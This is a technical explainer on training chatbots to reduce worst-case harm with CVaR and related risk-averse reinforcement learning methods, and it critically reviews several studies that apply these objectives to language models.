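If a release test shows that a model's worst conversations are too harmful, the developer needs a way to train a better model. Most methods adapt the policy gradient, which changes the probability of each sampled conversation according to its return.

Let θ be the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ log P of a conversation is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the conversation's probability fastest. Users' answers don't depend directly on θ, so this gradient is the sum of ∇ log π(y_h | s_h) over the assistant's replies. Ordinary training multiplies each conversation's gradient by the conversation's return minus a baseline, then moves θ along the average of the results. Conversations with returns above the baseline become more likely, and those with returns below it become less likely. Any constant can serve as the baseline because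 its effect cancels out on average.

### The gradient of CVaR

Tamar and colleagues extended this method to CVaR. Earlier formulas suited problems such as choosing a portfolio, where the investor's choice generally doesn't affect asset prices. A chatbot's parameters, however, affect which conversations happen, so they change the distribution of returns.

With f(z) as the probability density of the return and η as VaR, the derivation has five steps:

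1. CVaR is the average return in the tail: CVaR = (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz, taken over all z up to η.
2. A change in θ shifts probability between returns and also moves the threshold, so ∇CVaR = (1/α) [∫ z ∇f dz + η f(η) ∇η].
3. The tail always has probability α, so the two effects on its size must cancel: ∫ ∇f dz + f(η) ∇η = 0.
4. Using step 3 to replace f(η) ∇η in step 2 gives ∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (z − η) ∇f dz.
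5. Since ∇f = f ∇ log f, this integral is an average over the tail.

Tamar and colleagues show that the probability of the whole conversation can take the place of f, which gives

∇CVaR = E[(R − η) ∇ log P | R ≤ η].

The Rockafellar and Uryasev form gives the same result. At the best η, a small change in η does not affect CVaR, so only the effect of θ on the expected shortfall (η − R)₊ remains.

To estimate this gradient from a batch, the developer does the following:

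1. Hold N conversations with the current policy and calculate their returns.
2. Sort the returns from worst to best and use the one in place αN, rounded up, as η.
3. Give each conversation at or below η a weight of (R − η)/(αN), and every other conversation a weight of 0.
4. Multiply each conversation's gradient by its weight, add up the results, and move θ a small step in that direction.

The estimate is slightly biased because η comes from the same batch. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

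Suppose a batch of eight conversations has returns of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and −10, and α = 0.25. The tail contains the two worst conversations, so η is the second-worst return, 0. The conversation at −10 has a weight of (−10 − 0)/2 = −5, and the one at 0 has a weight of (0 − 0)/2 = 0. The update therefore uses only the conversation at −10 and makes the policy's replies in it less likely.

The conversation that sets the threshold always has zero weight. In a batch of 100 conversations with α = 0.01, the tail is a single conversation, which also sets the threshold, so the gradient is always zero. At the same α, a batch of 512 has six conversations in its tail, at most five of which have non-zero weight.

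Tamar and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large if we apply the ordinary policy gradient to the worst conversations without subtracting η. If we add 20 to every return in the example, the conversations don't change, but the two in the tail now have returns of 20 and 10. Without the subtraction, their weights are 10 and 5, so training makes the two worst conversations more likely.

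### When tied scores leave nothing to learn from

Suppose the scorer gives each conversation a return of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and three of the eight conversations fail. At α = 0.25, both conversations in the tail have a return of 0, which is also the threshold. Every weight is therefore zero, and the policy doesn't change despite the failures.

With pass/fail scores, a tail objective adds nothing useful to ordinary training on the mean, even when CVaR is computed exactly. If a share p of conversations fails, CVaR is 1 − p/α while p is below α, and 0 once p reaches α. When p is below α, maximising CVaR is the same as minimising the failure rate, which training on the mean already does. When p is above α, a small reduction in failures leaves CVaR at 0.

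In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call such a flat stretch a tail barrier and prove that training is very unlikely to get past it by luck. In their example, the worst 25% of episodes all have the same return, α is 0.05, and each batch has 400 episodes. With these settings, the chance of getting a useful batch within a million steps is less than one in ten million.

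If each conversation has a 37.5% chance of failing, larger batches make a zero gradient more likely. A batch of eight has a non-zero gradient only when exactly one conversation fails, which happens 11% of the time. With 80 conversations, the chance of a non-zero gradient is below 1%, because the failure rate in a larger batch is usually closer to the true rate.

Harm grades such as mild, moderate and severe often leave some batches with a zero gradient, because every conversation in the tail has the same grade. If 5% of conversations are mildly harmful, 0.1% are severely harmful and the rest are harmless, a batch of 512 almost always has enough mild conversations to fill the six places in its tail at α = 0.01. About 60% of batches have no severe conversation, so all six scores are equal and the batch produces no update. Training can still progress on the other batches.

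If nearly every score in the tail equals the threshold, a developer can use finer grades, average several scorers, or start with an α larger than the share of tied conversations. Adding random noise to break ties doesn't help, because the resulting weights depend on the noise and not on harm.

### Learning from good conversations

Even without ties, the CVaR gradient never uses good conversations. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. A short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes away an average of 32 points. A longer path avoids the zone.

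With ordinary training, the agent learned the short path, which has the better average. With the standard CVaR method (α = 0.05), it failed to learn the safe path, although it took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In most training steps, none of the worst episodes reached the guard or the target, so they all tied at −32 and the gradient was zero.

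A chatbot that handles half of its crisis conversations well could have the same problem. The tail update makes its bad replies less likely but doesn't favour helpful replies over other ways of avoiding bad ones, such as refusing to talk. A developer should suspect this problem if the tail improves while helpfulness falls, or if successful crisis conversations always have zero weight.

Greenberg and colleagues start training with the whole batch and gradually reduce the tail. At step m of M, the tail fraction is

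α_m = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(ρM)),

where ρ is the share of training over which it falls. They used ρ = 0.8. With 1,000 steps and a final α of 0.01, the tail fraction is 0.505 at step 400 and reaches 0.01 at step 800. This schedule spends only about 70 steps between 0.1 and 0.01. For a very small α, it may be better to reduce the fraction by a constant percentage at each step, which would bring it to 0.1 by step 400.

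In the maze, the schedule alone wasn't enough, because the agent learned the short path while α was large and didn't abandon it later. Greenberg and colleagues also report that starting from an ordinarily trained policy encourages the short path. This matters for chatbots because developers normally start from an ordinarily trained model. Such a model probably has fewer flat tails than a random policy, but it may have behaviors that are good on average and occasionally disastrous.

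Another remedy is to keep average reward in the objective and limit the CVaR of harm, so that good conversations still affect every update.

### Choosing which users to simulate

Greenberg and colleagues combined the schedule with the cross-entropy method, which learns to sample the contexts that lead to bad outcomes. For a chatbot, the context could be the type of simulated user and the situation they start from. Each training step would then work as follows:

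1. Draw 20% of the users from the original mix and 80% from an adjustable mix.
2. Give each conversation from the adjustable mix the importance sampling weight for its context. Conversations from the original mix have a weight of 1.
3. Use the conversations from the original mix to estimate the threshold.
4. Adjust the mix towards the contexts of the worst conversations, taking account of the weights.
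5. Calculate the CVaR gradient from all the conversations, again using the weights.

The original mix keeps every kind of user in training, since which users are difficult may change as the policy improves. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient by at least a factor of 1/α, or 100 at α = 0.01. They expect a smaller gain in practice because the adjustable mix can only approximate the tail.

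In the maze, the new sampling failed on its own because the optimiser still used only the worst returns. Combined with the schedule, it led the agent to the long path. In a driving test at α = 0.01, the agent's car followed another car that braked hard at only 0.2% of its decisions. The combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method had a worse CVaR than ordinary training.

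A third test involved allocating servers to handle user requests. The standard CVaR method kept eight servers running at all times, while the combined method normally used five and added more when demand rose. A developer would want a chatbot to adapt in a similar way, with extra caution in a crisis and ordinary helpfulness elsewhere.

This approach suits dialogue because the developer controls the simulated users. It changes only the mix of contexts, so each conversation needs one weight. This avoids the noise that comes from multiplying weights across many turns.

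However, clipping the weights can change the training objective. Greenberg and colleagues clip all weights to between 0.2 and 5 to keep training stable. Suppose crises make up 1% of the original mix and the sampler raises them to 20%. Each crisis should then have a weight of 0.05, but clipping would raise it to 0.2, giving crises about four times their original influence. A developer may welcome this change, but any description of the training should mention it.

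The sampler also depends on the harm scorer. If the scorer wrongly flags every conversation about medication, the sampler will produce more and more users who ask about medication, which increases the error's effect on training. Reading a sample of conversations from the adjusted mix every few hundred steps should reveal the problem.

### Carrying the threshold from one batch to the next

A threshold that the developer carries over between batches solves the problem of a tail with only one conversation in it. Prashanth (2014), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, updates the threshold after every episode. For harm scores, with a small step size ζ, the rule is:

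- if H ≥ η, raise η by ζ(1/α − 1)
- otherwise, lower η by ζ.

At α = 0.01, each conversation past the threshold raises it by 99ζ, and each of the others lowers it by ζ. These changes cancel out when 1% of conversations are past the threshold, which is then the VaR by definition. With a threshold carried over from earlier batches, even a batch of 100 can have a useful gradient, because a conversation in the tail no longer has to set the threshold it is measured against.

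The disadvantage is that the threshold lags behind the policy. Too few conversations will fall past η if the policy has improved, and too many if it has become worse. The developer can check for this by comparing α with the share of the last few thousand conversations from the original mix that fall past η.

Prashanth's method also enforces a limit on the CVaR of harm. It keeps harm separate from the main objective and multiplies any excess over the limit by a factor λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. λ rises when CVaR is above the limit, so training puts more weight on harm, and falls when CVaR is below it.

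Prashanth proves that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, but the proof requires a finite set of states and four learning speeds. The threshold has to adapt fastest, followed by the CVaR estimate, the policy, and then λ. Tamar and colleagues object that such schemes converge only as fast as their slowest part. They avoid this by recalculating the threshold from each batch, but the batches must be large enough to include an adequate sample of the worst outcomes.

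### Capping good returns

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but limit how much a good one can count. They maximise the average of min(R, C), where R is an episode's return and C is the cap. If C equals the VaR of the policy with the best possible CVaR, any policy that maximises this average also has the best CVaR.

The proof divides the sorted returns at α. For any policy, the worst share α contributes at most α × CVaR to the average, and the remaining share contributes at most (1 − α) × C, so

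E[min(R, C)] ≤ α × CVaR + (1 − α) × C.

The policy with the best CVaR reaches this limit because its worst returns are at or below C and its other returns are at or above C. A policy with a lower CVaR therefore has a lower average.

Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so Mead and colleagues move it gradually towards the current policy's VaR. They also set a minimum cap to prevent zero gradients. In the pass/fail example, a cap of 0.5 leaves failures at 0 and counts every pass as 0.5, so the two get different values again. The minimum is safe if it is no higher than the CVaR of a policy the developer knows is possible. For a chatbot, that could be a policy that always refuses. Mead and colleagues suggest setting the minimum slightly above that policy's CVaR, which makes ties less likely, but the guarantee may then no longer hold.

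A cap above the current VaR also reduces blindness to success. Early in training, most returns may fall below the cap, so the policy learns from nearly all of them, much as in ordinary training. As the policy improves, more returns reach the cap and training focuses on the tail.

The method can also divide the capped return among turns by setting each turn's reward to the change in the capped running total. With a cap of 1 and rewards of +1, +1 and −4, the running totals are 1, 2 and −2, and the capped totals are 1, 1 and −2, so the new rewards are +1, 0 and −3. This makes it easier to attribute the harm to the turn that caused it, but it requires a score for every turn. It also lets earlier benefit above the cap offset part of a later harm, so the harm of 4 counts as only 3. Capping benefit and harm together is therefore a poor choice if the developer doesn't want one to offset the other.

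### Combining an ordinary policy with a cautious one

Luo and colleagues begin from the observation that an agent may need to be cautious in only some states. They combine an ordinary policy π_n with an adjustable policy π′:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) π_n(a | s).

The weight w(s) is the probability of using the adjustable policy in state s, and the CVaR gradient trains both w and π′. In most of the experiments, the ordinary policy learns separately from all the stored episodes, including the good ones. The ordinary policy also raises returns early in training, which makes a tail of identical failures less likely.

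In a small maze, w was high only near the start, where the safe and risky routes split. The mixture had an advantage in this comparison because Luo and colleagues gave it the optimal ordinary policy in advance. They also tested two simulated robots that could move forwards or backwards, with large random rewards on one side. The mixture learned to move away from that side, while the standard CVaR method left both robots near their starting points.

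For a chatbot, this would resemble a router that sends some conversations to a more cautious model. It could work well if the router detects a crisis early, but a crisis that looks like casual chat would still go to the ordinary model. Running two large models also costs more. Using an existing assistant as the ordinary policy would save work but might give poor results. Luo and colleagues found that adding a pre-trained neural network policy frequently led to a suboptimal risk-averse policy.

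### Adding quantile gradients

CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. Luo and Delage use this to write the same objective in two ways:

(1 − ω) CVaR_α(R) + ω E[VaR_b(R)], with b drawn uniformly between 0 and α.

The value is the same for any ω between 0 and 1, but the two terms give different ways to estimate the gradient. The CVaR term uses only the worst episodes. VaR can be split into steps, so the other term lets the policy learn from every step of every episode.

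A second network predicts the distribution of future returns from each state as a list of quantiles. Each episode starts with a random level between 0 and α. After each reward, the method calculates the return still needed to reach the original VaR and finds the level at which the network predicts that return. It then makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the prediction at that level, and less likely if it was worse.

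Luo and Delage tested the methods on three simulated tasks, with ten runs for each and only 20 episodes per update. One task was a maze with a short route through a square with a highly variable reward. In the other two, the agent had to land a spacecraft or balance a pole while avoiding an area with random rewards. They set α to 0.1 in the maze and 0.2 in the other two tasks.

| Method | Maze | Spacecraft | Pole |
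|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | Failed | Lower returns | Cautious, but slow to learn |
| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than standard | Faster than standard |
| Return capping | High returns, but not always the safe route | High returns, but less reliably cautious | High returns, but didn't consistently avoid the noisy area |
| CVaR with quantile gradients | Safe route | Nearly always landed on the safe side | High returns and cautious |

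Return capping used the exact cap in the maze, so a poor estimate of the cap can't explain its failures there. The settings may partly explain them, since Mead and colleagues used a different training algorithm and found that return capping consistently outperformed their baselines. Luo and Delage were also testing their own method against competitors.

In the spacecraft and pole tasks, the agent loses almost nothing by being cautious, because the random rewards it avoids average zero. A chatbot usually becomes somewhat less helpful as it becomes more cautious. The quantile method also needs a reliable prediction of the range of outcomes, including rare severe ones, from a partial transcript. Luo and Delage don't know whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, but they suggest gradually reducing ω to 0, which leaves the standard CVaR gradient at the end of training.

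### Training on a bound from the mean and variance

The Cantelli method from Tangri and Calliess replaces the tail with a condition on the mean μ and variance σ² of harm. To keep the probability of harm above ℓ at or below ε, it requires μ ≤ ℓ and

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

The Cantelli estimate uses the mean and variance of harm. Any conversation with non-zero harm affects both, so the training signal doesn't depend on a few extreme cases. For N conversations, the estimate's relative variance is proportional to 1/(fN), where f is the share of conversations with some harm. For CVaR it is proportional to 1/(εN), where ε is the share of worst conversations that CVaR averages over. If f is 0.3 and ε is 0.01, the Cantelli estimate has about 1/30 of the relative variance, apart from constant factors.

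In a test with a simulated four-legged robot on a limited battery, the violation rate varied less in the second half of training with the Cantelli method (a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points) than with a CVaR constraint (1.68 points). The average reward was 81 with the Cantelli method, 123 with the CVaR constraint and 1,321 without a constraint.

Its guarantee was weaker in practice than the results suggest. On the robot task and a navigation task, every run ended without satisfying the Cantelli condition, so the inequality didn't guarantee that the violation rate would stay within the 2% limit. The actual rate still did in all the robot runs and 87% of the navigation runs.

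The bound is also loose when harm is rare. If only severe conversations contain any harm, f is tiny and the method loses its variance advantage. The method would work better with a scorer that gives small, meaningful scores to many conversations than with one that flags only serious violations.

### Tail weights within a group of replies

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, samples several replies to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average return from each reply's return and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A developer who adds a tail objective has to decide where in the calculation to apply these steps.

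For the batch of eight with six returns of 1, one of 0 and one of −10, the options at α = 0.25 give the following weights, before the constant factor 1/(αN):

| Method | Returns of 1 | Return of 0 | Return of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Select the worst two, subtract their average | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Cap all returns at 0, subtract the group average | +1.25 | +1.25 | −8.75 |
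| As above, then divide by the standard deviation | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Capping the rewards and then subtracting the full group's average is sound because, for a fixed cap, the average update points in the same direction as the CVaR gradient. It also gives good conversations a positive weight. Selecting the tail first and then subtracting its average is a mistake, because it makes the second-worst conversation more likely and gives the six better ones no weight.

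Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about severity. If the worst return were −100 instead of −10, the last row of the table would be the same. A group with seven returns of 1 and one of 0 would also produce that row if the developer standardised it without a cap. A mild failure and a disaster would then have the same effect on training. The developer can avoid this by dividing all groups by the same fixed number or not dividing at all.

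Group size also limits how small the tail fraction α can be. With eight replies to a prompt, a threshold within the group gives a non-zero gradient only if α is above 1/8, and α = 0.01 would require more than 100 replies. A single threshold across all prompts allows a smaller α, but it changes the objective from the worst outcomes for each prompt to the worst outcomes across all prompts. The developer can still subtract each group's average after applying the threshold.

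If all eight replies to a crisis message are equally harmful, subtracting their average score gives each reply a weight of zero. The policy has produced no better reply to learn from, so the developer may need to add good examples through supervised training before returning to reinforcement learning.

Developers often use gradient clipping, which scales down an update when its gradient exceeds a limit, and this can also weaken the tail signal. At α = 0.01, the tail term multiplies each conversation's excess harm by 100, so batches with severe conversations are the most likely to exceed the limit. Larger batches or a smaller λ would reduce the need for clipping.

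### Where to put the KL penalty

Subtracting the KL penalty from each return before finding the tail leaves most ordinary replies unrestrained and changes which conversations are in the tail. Suppose a harmless conversation has a return of 1 and ten replies, each about 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The log-ratios add up to about 30, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 3 and the return falls to about −2. This conversation could displace a mildly harmful one from the tail, and longer conversations can build up larger penalties.

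The penalty can also make a harmful reply look slightly less harmful than it is. If training has already made the reply ten times less likely than under the reference model, its log-ratio is −2.3, and subtracting the penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 raises the return by 0.23.

A separate penalty, averaged over all conversations, leaves only harm in the tail:

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to CVaR_α(H) ≤ ℓ.

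Keeping the penalty outside is the better default. It belongs inside only if a large departure from the reference model is itself the outcome the developer wants to prevent.

### A training procedure

The following procedure combines the parts that seem most useful for a chatbot. Nobody has tested this exact combination on conversations.

1. Fix the harm grades, α, the limit ℓ and the original mix of users.
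2. Hold several thousand conversations with the starting model, estimate η, and check how many scores are tied there.
3. At each training step, draw some starting contexts from the original mix and the rest from the adjustable one. Hold several conversations from each context.
4. Score benefit r and harm H separately, and calculate the excess harm u = (H − η)₊/α.
5. Weight each conversation's gradient by (r − r̄) − λ(u − ū), multiplied by its context weight. Here r̄ and ū are the averages for conversations from the same context.
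6. Add the KL penalty over all conversations and update the policy.
7. Update η from the original mix. If tied scores leave too few conversations past η, hold it just below the tied grade.
8. Estimate CVaR as η plus the average of u on the original mix. Raise λ slowly if this is above ℓ, and lower it slowly otherwise, but never below 0.

Apart from sampling error, the estimate in step 8 can't be lower than the true CVaR, because CVaR is the minimum of this expression over η. If the threshold lags behind the policy, the estimate therefore overstates harm.

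The developer should log these quantities throughout training:

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of original-mix conversations past η | Far from α over several thousand conversations |
| Number of conversations with non-zero excess harm | Zero in most batches |
| Share of the tail tied at η | Close to 100% |
| Context weights | Many clipped, or a few much larger than the rest |
| Gradient clipping | Much more frequent in batches with severe conversations |
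| λ | Keeps rising, so the limit may be unreachable |
| Benefit and refusal rate, by type of user | Benefit falls or refusals rise among ordinary users |
| KL divergence, by type of user | Grows quickly in ordinary conversations |
| Harm according to a separate judge | Doesn't improve when the training score does |

Greenberg and colleagues tested the policy every ten steps and kept the version with the best estimated CVaR. This is sensible, but it makes the chosen version look better than it is. If 25 versions were equally good and each CVaR estimate had a standard error of 0.28, the best estimate would be about 0.55 points too high. The developer should therefore run the release test on conversations that were not used to choose the version.

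## What experiments on language models have shown

The methods in the previous section have been tested mostly on mazes, robots and other simulated tasks. The four studies below apply related objectives to language models, but each objective covers only one completion or reply, so none of the studies trains a model on the CVaR of harm across a conversation with a user.

| Study | Objective | Tail in training |
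|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Average score of the worst completions, minus a KL penalty | Pooled; the worst 20–40% of a batch in the published comparison of settings |
| Liu and colleagues | CVaR of the replies to each prompt, with the KL penalty inside | Per-context; α from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* | Average reward, with a limit based on the sorted list of harm scores | Pooled; the worst 10% in the CVaR version |
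| Zhang and colleagues | Risk-adjusted reward, with a limit on risk-adjusted harm | Nested; applied at every token |

### Training on the worst completions in each batch

Chaudhary and colleagues worked with text completion. Their main model was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, which had to finish texts that other people had started:

- **IMDB.** The model reads up to 64 tokens of a film review and adds up to 48 more. A classifier scores how positive the result is.
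- **Jigsaw.** The model reads up to eight tokens of an online comment and adds up to 32. A second classifier scores toxicity.
- **RealToxicityPrompts.** The model reads up to 32 tokens and adds 32, with the same toxicity classifier.

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on positive or non-toxic text. In each step of risk-averse training, the model then completed a batch of prompts and a fixed reward model scored the completions. Updates used the whole batch at first, then gradually narrowed to the lowest-scoring share α, as in the schedule from Greenberg and colleagues.

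| Model | IMDB | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Higher scores are better. Quark is an earlier method for making a model unlearn unwanted behaviour, and this test applied it to a larger version of GPT-2. Risk-averse RLHF scored highest on all three tasks. Its two toxicity gains over ordinary RLHF look reliable because each is at least five times its standard error across three training runs. The IMDB gain of 0.72 is only about twice its standard error, and with so few runs its 95% interval includes 0.

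The tail in these scores consists of the worst prompts. For IMDB, Chaudhary and colleagues took the prompts that scored −2.5 or lower and averaged the scores of the model's completions. The result would be the same if the model wrote something vile after 1% of the friendly prompts. Good completions of the negative prompts can also offset terrible ones. A CVaR would rank the completions by their own scores, whatever the prompt.

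The update also differs from the CVaR gradient. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common optimiser for RLHF, which compares each completion's return with a predicted return. Chaudhary and colleagues fit the prediction only to the selected completions, so a bad completion can become more likely if its return is higher than predicted. The same can happen when a developer selects the tail and subtracts its average return.

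The method probably works anyway because it selects difficult prompts. Completions that follow an insult or a damning review tend to score badly, so the method often selects them. If this explanation is right, ordinary training with more of these prompts might have achieved much the same result.

Risk-averse RLHF did better than ordinary RLHF across all prompts, even though ordinary RLHF maximises the average. This may be because the risk-averse model moved further from its starting point. Its KL penalty applied only to the selected completions, so it may have been freer to change on the others. Separating this effect from that of risk aversion would require comparing the models at the same KL divergence or giving ordinary RLHF a smaller penalty.

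A single run with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, gave a smaller gain on IMDB, from −1.51 to −1.11. A 24-hour limit on computing time restricted training to 70% of the data.

### One model for many tail fractions

To make α adjustable after training, Liu and colleagues freeze the original model and add five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. A small network converts α into weights for mixing the five sets, and another predicts the tail threshold from the prompt and α. For Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

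At each training step, Liu and colleagues used eight prompts, with 32 replies to each, and chose α for each prompt at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They tested the model at the values in between. It wrote 64 replies to each new prompt, and they averaged the scores of the worst fraction α of those replies, which at α = 0.2 meant the worst 13.

They compared this model with separate policies, each trained at one α by the method of Chaudhary and colleagues. On the Safe-RLHF task, which covers 19 categories of harm, the score is the negative of a cost model's output. On IMDB, it is the probability that a classifier assigns to positive sentiment, and higher scores are better on both tasks.

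| Pythia-70M policy | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.8 | IMDB, α = 0.2 | IMDB, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Conditioned on α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The gap between 5.57 and 8.48 is the most direct evidence here that training on a smaller tail improves the tail. No policy in the comparison was trained on the plain average, but α = 0.9 comes close to it. On IMDB, the policy trained at 0.9 had a worse tail than the original model even though its average over the worst 80% of replies rose sharply, which is the pattern a developer would fear from training on averages.

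The conditioned model's behavior also changed with its setting. On the Safe-RLHF task, Liu and colleagues found that the score for the worst 20% of replies fell from 8.55 at a setting of 0.16 to 6.12 at a setting of 0.46. Writing the desired α into the original model's prompt worked much less well, scoring 0.98 at α = 0.2.

On Safe-RLHF, however, it isn't clear why anyone would want a larger α. The policy trained at α = 0.1 came within 0.06 points of the conditioned model at all four tail fractions, and that gap is smaller than the spread between training runs. The trade-off was larger on IMDB, where the policy trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.79 at α = 0.8 and the conditioned model scored 0.90. But the standard deviation across five runs was 0.25 for the fixed policy and 0.20 for the conditioned model, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

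Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error at values of α between the training values. If the model falls short of the best possible CVaR by at most ε at each training value, and neighbouring values are at most h apart, the shortfall anywhere in the range is at most

ε + 2Lh,

where L limits how fast CVaR can change with α. In the proof, L contains the factor 1/α_min, with α_min as the smallest tail fraction in the range. Extending the range from 0.1 to 0.01 would therefore weaken the guarantee about tenfold, unless the training values were about ten times closer together.

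Some of the published figures can't be right as described. For the IMDB policy trained at 0.9, the worst 60% of replies average 0.69 and the worst 80% average 0.89. The replies between those two points would then have to average

(0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49,

but the score is a probability and can't exceed 1. The Safe-RLHF figures for the policy trained at 0.7 have a similar problem. They imply that the replies between the 40% and 60% points average 12.6, and that the better replies between 60% and 80% average only 10.3.

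The results for larger models are inconclusive. All 60 scores for fixed policies based on Pythia-2.8B differ from the matching Pythia-70M scores by a constant amount within each task. The Pythia-2.8B scores are exactly 0.05 higher on Safe-RLHF, and the differences are 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tested only on Safe-RLHF, where all 20 of its fixed-policy scores are 0.11 or 0.12 above those for Pythia-70M.

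Scores from separately trained models of such different sizes wouldn't normally differ by a constant. It is also strange that the original Llama model, which already had safety training, scored −2.70 at α = 0.2, almost the same as the tiny Pythia model. The conditioned Llama model scored 8.68. Somebody should reproduce these results before a developer relies on them.

### Limiting the whole list of harm scores

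*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* presents a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It maximises average reward, as Safe RLHF does, but it replaces the ceiling on average harm with a comparison of two sorted lists. One contains the harm scores of the policy's replies, and the other those of the reference model. With Q_ref(q) and Q_π(q) as the scores at position q in the two lists, and w(q) as the weight of that position, RAD requires

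∫₀¹ w(q) (Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))₊ dq ≥ κ.

The expression adds up the gaps wherever the policy is less harmful than the reference and counts the other positions as 0. The researchers point out that a large enough total therefore doesn't show that the policy dominates the reference.

Suppose the reference gives nine replies with a harm of 0 and one with a harm of 20. A new policy gives nine replies at −12 and one at 60. With equal weights, the total is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which passes the limit of κ = 10 that the researchers used. Average harm falls from 2 to −4.8, but the worst reply is three times as harmful as before.

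CVaR weights at α = 0.1 would catch this failure because only the worst reply would count, but they could still miss a smaller failure inside the tail. For example, among 1,000 replies, 99 of the worst 100 could each improve by 12 points while the very worst became 400 points worse. The weighted total would be 11.88, still above the limit, and CVaR would improve by 7.88.

The researchers calculate the total through optimal transport, the problem of rearranging one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Moving from a policy score x to a higher reference score y adds a penalty of y − x, and moving to a lower score adds none. Matching the two lists of scores in sorted order minimizes the total penalty, which is then the sum of the positive gaps. Blurring the matching slightly makes this total change smoothly with the policy, which gives training a usable gradient.

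In the update, a reply earns a bonus for each weighted position in the policy's sorted list where its score is no higher than the score at that position. With CVaR weights, every reply outside the tail earns the same full bonus, and the worst replies earn the least. This resembles capping good returns, and it lets good replies contribute to learning. But apart from the effect of the blur, positions where the policy is already worse than the reference give no bonus, so the limit can provide the least correction where the policy most needs it.

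The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on general instructions. They trained a reward model and a cost model on human comparisons of helpfulness and harm from the BeaverTails dataset, then trained several versions of RAD with different weights. The final column below shows results on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two replies was less harmful.

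| Model | Safe replies on BeaverTails | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0%, 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6%, 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6%, 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2%, 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7%, 25.5% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4%, 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0%, 19.9% |

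After supervised fine-tuning alone, 55% of replies were safe. On BeaverTails, 7% of replies were unsafe with Safe RLHF and 3% with the CVaR version, which barely varied across three runs. The equal-weight and VaR versions produced slightly fewer safe replies than Safe RLHF and varied much more. So the gain came from putting more weight on a range of bad outcomes, since comparing full lists wasn't enough by itself.

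Even this conclusion needs some caution, because Safe RLHF's optimiser used a second network to predict returns, while RAD's compared two replies to each prompt. Testing Safe RLHF with RAD's optimiser would show how much of the gain comes from the objective.

The researchers also report a "dominance difference", which subtracts the gaps in one direction from the gaps in the other. This equals the difference between the two models' weighted average harm. It is useful, but a positive value doesn't show dominance, and neither does the training limit. A plot of both sorted lists, with the worst 1% enlarged, would show directly whether one model dominates the other.

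### Risk at every token

Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), a method from Zhang and colleagues, aims to suppress rare, high-impact harm and to keep the model from drifting too far from the reference model.

RSA first trains for reward and then for safety, so it doesn't have to balance both at once. The best policy for the first stage has a simple form. In a given state, the probability of token z is proportional to

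π_ref(z) × exp(Q(z)/β),

where Q(z) is the risk-adjusted value of the rest of the reply if the model chooses z. With β = 0.1, a token whose value is 0.1 higher than another's gains a factor of about 2.7 over it, compared with the reference model. The second stage starts from this policy and applies the limit on harm.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method never lowers the reward from one update to the next and always keeps harm within the limit. In experiments on text generation and multi-turn conversations, they report high helpfulness, strong safety and a significant reduction in rare but serious harm.

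Testing on conversations is an advance over testing on film reviews. But the training objective still covers only the tokens of one response to a fixed prompt, so the risk doesn't include the user's possible reactions.

### What happened to helpfulness

Chaudhary and colleagues used perplexity to check whether their model still produced coherent language. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability that a model gives to each word of a text, so lower is better. On IMDB it rose from 44.3 with ordinary RLHF to 47.4 with risk-averse RLHF, so the average probability fell from 2.26% to 2.11%. With GPT-J it rose from 22.1 to 23.0.

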